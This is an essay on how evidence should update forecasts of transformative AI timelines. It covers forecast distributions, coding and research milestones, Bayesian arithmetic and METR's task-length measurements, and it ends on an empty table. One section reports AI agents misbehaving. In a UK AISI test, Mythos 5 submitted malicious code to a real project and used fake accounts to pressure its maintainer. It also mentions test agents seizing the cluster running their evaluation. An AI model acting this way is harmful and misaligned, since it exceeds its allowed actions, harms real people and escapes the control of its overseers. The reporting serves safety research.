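# Evidence that should update forecasts of transformative AI timelines

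## What timeline forecasts predict and what it means to update them

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. People use these estimates to judge how soon safety methods, laws and career plans have to be ready. Forecasters revise them often, and those who look at the same data can still disagree by a decade or more. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from people forecasting different things or quoting different parts of the same forecast.

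### A spread of dates

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive, with some probability left for "never". People usually quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a new model and new forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In it, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave full automation of coding a 10 percent chance by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. His median is five years after the 10 percent date but more than fifty years before the 90 percent date.

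Different evidence bears on a forecast's median and its 90th percentile, so they can move by very different amounts. With Lifland's settings, the group's computer model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. When Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that the model leaves out, the median moved by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years.

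The early end of a forecast can even move in the opposite direction from the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, set the median a year later than the model's output but also widened the distribution on both sides. Kokotajlo put 9 percent on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and 6 percent on there being no AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) even in 2050. "Timelines got longer" accurately described the change in the median but would have misled anyone planning for the next twelve months.

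Because these distributions have a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually falls before the median. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the Guardian and others had compared the most likely year from the April 2025 forecast with the new model's output at median settings. That output isn't the median of the new forecast either, because running the model once with every input set to its median can give quite a different date from the median of thousands of runs. The group's medians had moved later, but the newspapers' comparison didn't measure by how much.

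### The milestones

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used roughly this definition. It estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and gave a median arrival date of 2050. The definition captures what most people care about, but it is almost no use for testing a forecast, because nobody could have named the year the industrial revolution arrived. Forecasters therefore use narrower milestones, including three from the AI Futures Project that come up often.

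*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the December 2025 model's more exact definition, an AI replaces every human coder at a present-day company and gets 5 percent of the company's computing power. The AI is an AC if the project then moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. People still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

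A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, takes over that job too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Unlike an SAR, an AC may lack "research taste", the group's term for skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

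Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, goes beyond AI research. It can match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Under the December model's test, a system placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare would have to be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. It would have to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

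None of the three is transformative AI by definition. TED-AI comes closest, but it describes an ability, and a company could have such a system for months before the wider economy changed noticeably. Such differences in definition can shift a forecast date by decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the December 2025 post, produced a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 under another definition. The answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

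Timeline forecasts are usually conditional as well. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that an SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies impose one and no SAR arrives in 2027, that alone won't show that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

### Why danger is a different target

The date forecast for AC or SAR may differ from the date on which AI becomes dangerous. In a November 2026 post, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, separated several things that people mean by "timelines". They include the time until some system has a particular ability, until it has some effect on the physical world, until AI runs AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, and until a point of no return after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Visible takeover and the death of everyone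 would come later.

All of these depend on capability, but most depend on other things too. The danger from a system at a given level of capability varies with how it behaves, who uses it and for what, and which safeguards are in place. Lifland and colleagues' alarm about 2027, for example, rests partly on claims about behaviour and safeguards. They argue that companies are not on track to align an SAR, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one, and maybe the trained model itself. Someone who rejected both claims could accept the 2027 date and be much less alarmed.

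Serious harm could also come well before any of the milestones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, list the autonomous development of chemical or biological weapons, and self-replication outside human control, among the things a sufficiently capable AI could do. It isn't obvious that either requires a system better than the best human researchers, and a malicious user could supply some of what the system lacks. So evidence that moves the forecast AC date three years later doesn't guarantee three more years of safety, and a better safeguard can reduce the danger without changing any capability date. Capability forecasts still matter for safety because many leading developers have promised to choose their safeguards according to measured capabilities, and they can use the forecasts to estimate when those safeguards must be ready.

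### Task length as a yardstick

To forecast a milestone, people need something they can measure now and extrapolate towards it. Since March 2025 the most prominent candidate has been the time horizon, introduced and still tracked by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human takes, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that it had risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Forecasters adopted it because task lengths can extend to a day, a month or a year, whereas ordinary benchmarks run out of hard questions within a year or two and can't place GPT-2 and a modern system on one scale. A 2026 METR note by one of the paper's main authors corrected the common misreading that the horizon is how long an AI can work unattended. AI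 agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly software work, and the measure has been losing some of its standing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

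Most arguments about the time horizon concern the shape of its growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the line bends upward. Suppose an AI's horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes six months. In the exponential column below, every doubling takes six months. In the superexponential column, each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before.

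| Doublings | Time horizon | Months elapsed, exponential | Months elapsed, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 12 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 18 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 24 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 64 hours | 36 | 22.1 |
| 8 | 256 hours | 48 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 60 | 26.8 |

The exponential and superexponential paths reach a four-hour horizon about five weeks apart. They reach 1,024 hours, around six months of full-time work, 33 months apart. The doubling times on the superexponential path add up to less than 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months however many doublings there are, so in theory the horizon passes every finite length before month 30. On the exponential path, the horizon keeps growing but is finite at every date.

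### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Updating a forecast means changing its probabilities after learning something, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The prior is the probability before the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The posterior is the probability afterwards. In odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

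Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that an AC will arrive within two years, which is odds of 1 to 3. A new model then has a much longer time horizon than the trend implied. The forecaster judges that this result was 60 percent likely if an AC will arrive within two years and 20 percent likely if it won't. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 3, so the probability rises to 50 percent.

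That formula doesn't include how dramatic the observation feels. Suppose an AI company announces that AI is greatly speeding up its own research. If the company would probably have made the announcement anyway, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly change.

After METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Soon after, in November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that they should have made many of those updates months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. Waiting for an outside check was right if the companies' statements had a likelihood ratio near 1. A ratio of exactly 1 is hard to defend, though, so at least part of the complaint seems fair.

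An observation that was unlikely under a model counts against that model only to the extent that it was more likely under a rival, and only if the observation is sound. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up overall progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group then inferred a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's report, but METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

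Some revisions involve no new observations. When the group replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. For instance, the old model had neglected diminishing returns to software research. The later date was therefore not a sign that AI had slowed down.

### Why expected updates cancel

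For the forecaster who started at 25 percent, the chance of a surprisingly long horizon before the new model's result came in was 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 30 percent. Seeing one would raise the forecast to 50 percent, and not seeing one would lower it to 0.25 × 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 14 percent. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 25 percent.

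For any forecaster with consistent probabilities, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. Someone who expects the next revision, on average, to make an early AC more probable should raise their probability now, because it is already too low.

The rule constrains only the average move. The forecaster in the example can consistently say with 70 percent confidence that the next move will be downward, because the less likely upward move is bigger. The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, such as an AC by the end of 2028, and not to the median date. Suppose someone puts 9 percent on arrival by the end of this year and the year ends without it. Those 9 points have to go to later dates, and the median shifts to the date that was previously at the 54.5 percent mark. The forecaster could have predicted that shift with 91 percent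 confidence, which was the probability that the milestone would not arrive this year.

Kokotajlo's forecast of December 2025 is a real example of where the rule applies. Kokotajlo put the AC median at 2030 but mentioned some private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. Kokotajlo planned to revisit the forecast within one to three months and expected to shorten it by an unclear amount. Even an unclear amount has an average, and to the extent that the published numbers left it out, they were later than Kokotajlo's own beliefs implied. In April 2026, the median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But the reasons that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave were public, including a new version of METR's measurements and the strength of a newly released model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the move doesn't show whether the private information was reliable.

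## Choosing in advance which observations would change a forecast

When METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to bring their dates forward, Mowshowitz asked in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) what they had expected such a report to find. A forecaster who had written down an expectation could have answered by comparing it with the result. Without one, the forecaster has to judge afterwards how surprising the result was. Choosing the evidence in advance is safer because most things look less surprising once they have happened.

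### Finding where two hypotheses disagree

The method needs two hypotheses that can't both be true. For example, in the fast world an SAR arrives by the end of 2028, and in the slow world it doesn't. The forecaster picks an observation that will either have happened or not by a known date, and writes down how probable it is in each world. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the forecaster drops the observation.

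Suppose the forecaster gives the fast world a probability of 20 percent and chooses to watch whether AI agents can complete most of a set of messy, month-long software projects, with vague goals and colleagues to consult, by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks this has a 40 percent chance of happening in the fast world and a 10 percent chance in the slow one. The overall chance of seeing it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 16 percent. Each world contributes half of that, so seeing it raises the probability of the fast world to 50 percent. The chance of not seeing it is 84 percent, of which the fast world contributes 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, so not seeing it lowers the probability of the fast world to about 14 percent. The two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the original 20 percent.

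What the forecaster can work out beforehand is the average size of the move, ignoring its direction. Here the forecast rises by 30 points 16 percent of the time and falls by 5.7 points the rest of the time, which makes 9.6 points on average. In general, for a prior *p* and an observation with probability *a* in the fast world and *b* in the slow world:

average size of move = 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|

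So an observation is worth waiting for when the difference between its probabilities in the fast and slow worlds is large. A large likelihood ratio isn't enough. An event with a 2 percent chance in the fast world and a 0.1 percent chance in the slow one has a ratio of 20 and would raise the forecast from 20 percent to 83. But it would happen only about one time in 200, so the forecast would move by an average of only 0.6 percentage points.

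### A ranking

The table applies this to seven kinds of news that people cite in arguments about timelines. The probabilities are illustrative guesses about 2027, and readers can substitute their own. Every row starts with a 20 percent probability of the fast world.

| Observation during 2027 | Chance in fast world | Chance in slow world | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen | Average move, in points |
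|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research by much more than in 2026 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 16.0 |
| The time horizon doubles in under three months | 50% | 15% | 45% | 13% | 11.2 |
| Agents complete most messy, month-long projects | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% | 9.6 |
| AI settles another famous problem in mathematics | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% | 3.2 |
| A company publishes a startling demonstration | 95% | 88% | 21% | 9% | 2.2 |
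| A model sets a record on a nearly saturated test | 99% | 96% | 20% | 6% | 1.0 |
| Investment in AI grows again | 95% | 93% | 20% | 15% | 0.6 |

Measured acceleration of AI research comes first because the fast world more or less requires it. Getting from today's systems to an SAR in two years is hard unless AI does a growing share of the work. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, gave an SAR only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029 until METR's report on Anthropic moved the group's forecasts to 2027. The weakness of this evidence is that outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, as Mother Jones reported in November 2026.

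The time horizon has a longer public record, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues still called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. But only a change in its growth rate should move a forecast much, since the horizon is expected to keep rising for a while in both worlds. Some sceptics also expect METR's trend to continue but doubt that it will carry over to an engineer's actual job. For them, the second row provides nearly no evidence and the third should be at the top. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that work inside OpenAI and Google already shows a gap between the trend and actual jobs. I've put messy work third because success by the end of 2027 is unlikely in either world, and good measurements are scarce.

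Single demonstrations rank low because companies choose which ones to publish. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). Nobody outside the companies knows how many such failures there are for each success. Impressions of a single model are also hard to use. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80 percent reliability time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He may well have been right, but nobody else can check that change without a stated threshold for "impressive".

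On a saturated test, one with too few hard tasks left, a strong model scores near the top whichever forecast is right. The time horizon can also become less informative for this reason. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warned that METR's tasks might stop giving useful measurements beyond about eight hours.

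Investment ranks last because investors can't tell the two worlds apart much better than forecasters can. It is also a cause of progress, and recent gains have come alongside huge amounts of money and computing power that may not continue. A collapse in spending would delay transformative AI by slowing the work, so spending belongs in a forecasting model as an input. Revenue, which Lifland and colleagues have tried as a predictor of coding automation, is more promising because customers are paying for something they use.

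### What the mathematical proofs are worth

The fourth row would have ranked higher a year earlier. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, 2026). In October an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

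On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof was verified in Lean, a proof-checking language, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Computer scientists had long treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, according to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026).

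The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how this run of results had helped change Patel's mind. The essay appeared on November 13, before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

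One objection is that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand something, and a proof is often valuable for the theory it leads to. AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains a better model, and they don't much mind if nobody understands why it works. Patel adds that researchers already had most of the ideas behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, before the 2017 paper that introduced it. On this view, an extremely persistent system that is good at combining known ideas could make a lot of progress in AI research.

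The analogy holds only if a computer can check AI research as easily as it checks a proof. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure of progress that a system can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, offered several candidates: how well a model predicts text withheld from its training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has seen nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The prediction measure is a good answer, because companies already rely on it. But checking a finished proof takes little computation, while finding out whether a training recipe works can take a large and expensive training run. That seems to be the weakest point in the analogy, especially for a system that needs thousands of attempts.

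Even within programming, an AI's time horizon depends heavily on whether a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's.

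People have also read too much into mathematical ability before. Around 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson thought winning gold would be one more benchmark. AI reached that standard in 2025, and in *Grant Sanderson* (2026) Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right. Patel also accepts that GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, can't do a video editor's job.

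How far the proofs should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster thought a slow world would look like. Suppose the chance of a run of proofs like this by the end of 2026 was 60 percent in the fast world. If "slow" meant that AI would stall across the board, the chance in the slow world might have been 5 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and a 20 percent forecast for the fast world rises to 75 percent. If "slow" meant that AI would advance quickly wherever a computer can check the answer and slowly elsewhere, the chance in the slow world might have been 40 percent. The ratio is then 1.5, and the same forecast rises to only 27 percent.

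Patel had more reason to update than most, having asked Anthropic's chief executive two years earlier why language models, with all their knowledge, weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. The proofs directly answer that doubt, but not Patel's other long-standing doubt, that models can't learn on the job.

Counting every theorem separately would also be a mistake. Multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 1.5 gives 58, but ten proofs from closely related models mostly reflect one fact about those models. And now that the run has happened, we should expect more such proofs in both worlds.

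Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait after all these results. In the November 27 debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within three years and a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the explosion above 50 percent. Erdil attributed the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AIs could keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, with each gain feeding the next through many orders of magnitude. Faster research on the same chips would test this idea far better than more theorems would, which is another reason for the top row of the table. Closing the gap wouldn't take an enormous surprise, since going from 20 percent to 50 requires a likelihood ratio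 of 4, the same as in the example of the month-long projects.

### Evidence about danger

Some of the most alarming news of 2026 has little bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. On July 28 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine test of AI models' hacking ability. The institute ran one exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed and caused no real-world harm.

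*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported that in simulated replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the attacks, according to The Indian Express (*UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026).

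The incident does show that by July 2026 a model could plan and begin a multi-step attack through a software supplier, including the use of fake identities. Anyone who had expected this capability to arrive in 2028 should correct that date. But the likelihood ratio for the date of an SAR is close to 1, because a model with Mythos 5's abilities could misbehave like this whether the next big advance was one year away or ten.

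Misbehaviour doesn't rise neatly with ability either. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) that when Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 percent of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. But UK AISI found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two of its OpenAI predecessors.

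The incident mainly bears on how dangerous a capable system would be once it existed. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that an AI able to cause a catastrophe will exist by the end of 2028, and a 10 percent chance that such an AI would cause one. The combined risk is 3 percent. If the incident raises the second estimate to 20 percent, the combined risk doubles to 6 percent, but the forecast of when such an AI will exist doesn't change. How much the incident should raise the second estimate is debatable. The institute had left internet access on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the follow-up covered only hacking tests, so the 83 percent figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

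Incidents can indirectly affect when transformative AI arrives, probably by delaying it. Governments may respond with restrictions, and a company that can't trust the AI systems doing its research has to spend time checking their work.

In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) uses both kinds of evidence. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two because AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has mathematics. The argument about danger relies on separate evidence, an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor aimed at full control. A reader could accept that account and still not expect much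 more capable agents until the 2030s.

### Writing the commitment down

In spring 2025, soon after METR published its first time horizons, someone asked Kokotajlo whether the latest models had changed the forecast. Kokotajlo decided to wait. If the trend was already accelerating, that would be clear by the summer, and Kokotajlo would shorten the forecast.

Kokotajlo's condition was better than most public forecasting because it specified a measurement, a deadline and a direction. It didn't specify the growth rate that would count as acceleration, the size of the revision, or what would follow if the summer was ambiguous, as it turned out to be. By August, according to Redwood Research, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. But the data also fitted a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by growth at close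 to the historical rate, so Kokotajlo could reasonably have called the condition met or unmet.

Greenblatt made a more exact forecast shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, predicting a horizon of about 2.75 hours. A horizon of more than 6 hours, two doublings above o3's, would point to fast progress, while a result below the trend would count against it. Greenblatt also warned that 2 hours and 3 hours are hard to tell apart. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt then lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 percent to about 15, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45. The cut from 25 to 15 implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, so Greenblatt was treating the year's evidence as roughly half as probable if automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical average, so someone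 comparing it only with the past might have shortened their timeline, but Greenblatt lengthened it because progress was slower than a short timeline would imply.

A usable version of Kokotajlo's statement for 2027 could look like this, again starting from 20 percent on the fast world:

| Doubling time of the horizon over 2027 | Chance in fast world | Chance in slow world | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
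| Under 3 months | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 3 to 5 months | 35% | 45% | 16% |
| Over 5 months | 15% | 40% | 9% |

With these numbers, growth that stays on trend is mild evidence for the slow world, which is easy to miss when only dramatic results make the news. The forecaster should also say which models count, require enough of them that a single release can't determine the outcome, and cancel the commitment if METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models.

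Forecasts of a distant milestone need intermediate predictions, because without them a forecast is almost impossible to mark wrong until the date arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date but put the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6 percent. It complained that the company hadn't defined the prediction precisely or said what should happen on the way.

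Slow forecasts also need observations chosen in advance, partly so that nobody counts the wrong developments against them. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both would be striking, but Erdil already expects them while holding a median forecast of 2040, so neither would be a reason to change it.

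## Reading a task-length measurement and its margin of error

A forecaster who has promised to act on the next time horizon needs to know how far that number could move by chance. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a METR note that he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Much of that uncertainty comes from the way METR combines results from many tasks into a single number.

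### From tasks to a curve

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program marks every attempt as pass or fail.

METR measures how long a task takes a person by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than the arithmetic mean of two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count about four human attempts at a typical task in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate.

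Other reasonable choices would give different task lengths. Kwa estimates that using an ordinary average would raise the times by about 25 percent. Counting a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours would raise them further, while hiring engineers from a top AI lab would lower them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is tiny and biased, and it is certainly small. But if METR's contractors were all 30 percent too slow, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the growth rate wouldn't change. Errors confined to the long tasks are a bigger worry. METR has no human times for most of those tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, as Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out.

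METR then runs each AI on every task about six to eight independent times, inside a "scaffold", the software that gives the AI tools and manages its steps. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold beforehand on a separate set of tasks. Afterwards, staff search the runs for cheating, first with software and then by hand. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100 percent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones, with the task length on a logarithmic scale. In a form that is easy to compute:

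chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2 for any *β*, which is why *h* is the horizon. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the AI's actual passes and failures most probable.

Suppose two AIs both have a horizon of 4 hours, but one has a *β* of 1 and the other a *β* of 0.5:

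| Human time for the task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The second AI is worse at short tasks and better at long ones, but both would appear at the same height on METR's headline chart.

Even among tasks about as long as its 50 percent horizon, an AI's chance of success varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, the AI either passed every time or failed every time, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the runs were independent and METR's curve were right.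 Running the same task again therefore adds little information, and METR can't shrink its error bars much without writing more tasks.

### Where the interval comes from

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data it already has. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR draws families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It fits the curve to this resampled data, records the horizon and repeats the process. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the recorded horizons.

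METR also weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the result. A family of 16 near-identical tasks, for example, counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Resampling shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. METR thinks this is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But every resample uses the same human times and the same kind of curve, so the interval leaves out errors in both.

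The errors in the human times are large. In a March 2026 research note, METR estimated that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably the ones whose times METR has overestimated, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam are partly lucky. This makes an AI's horizon look too long when it passes them. To gauge the effect, METR added random noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to no noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise could cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent. The extrapolation is uncertain, though, and METR couldn't rule out a cut of zero or of 60 percent.

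### How the estimates moved in 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an AI could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

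Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11 percent and its interval narrowed a lot. Estimates for some other models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes; Greenblatt had used the earlier figure to lengthen a forecast in August 2025. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Because the older models' horizons mostly fell and the newer models' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models themselves had not changed, so a forecaster who compares an old figure for one model with a new figure for another may be measuring the effect of the switch between task suites.

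The testing software also affects the measurement. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower with Inspect. METR judged these differences small compared with the effect of changing the tasks, but Sonnet's increase of about a third is larger than many of the widely reported gaps between rival models.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The old procedure included a penalty that made every curve a little too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) cites that interval in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* to warn against reading the result as proof of acceleration. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is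 extremely noisy, we really mean it."

| Model | Suite and date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
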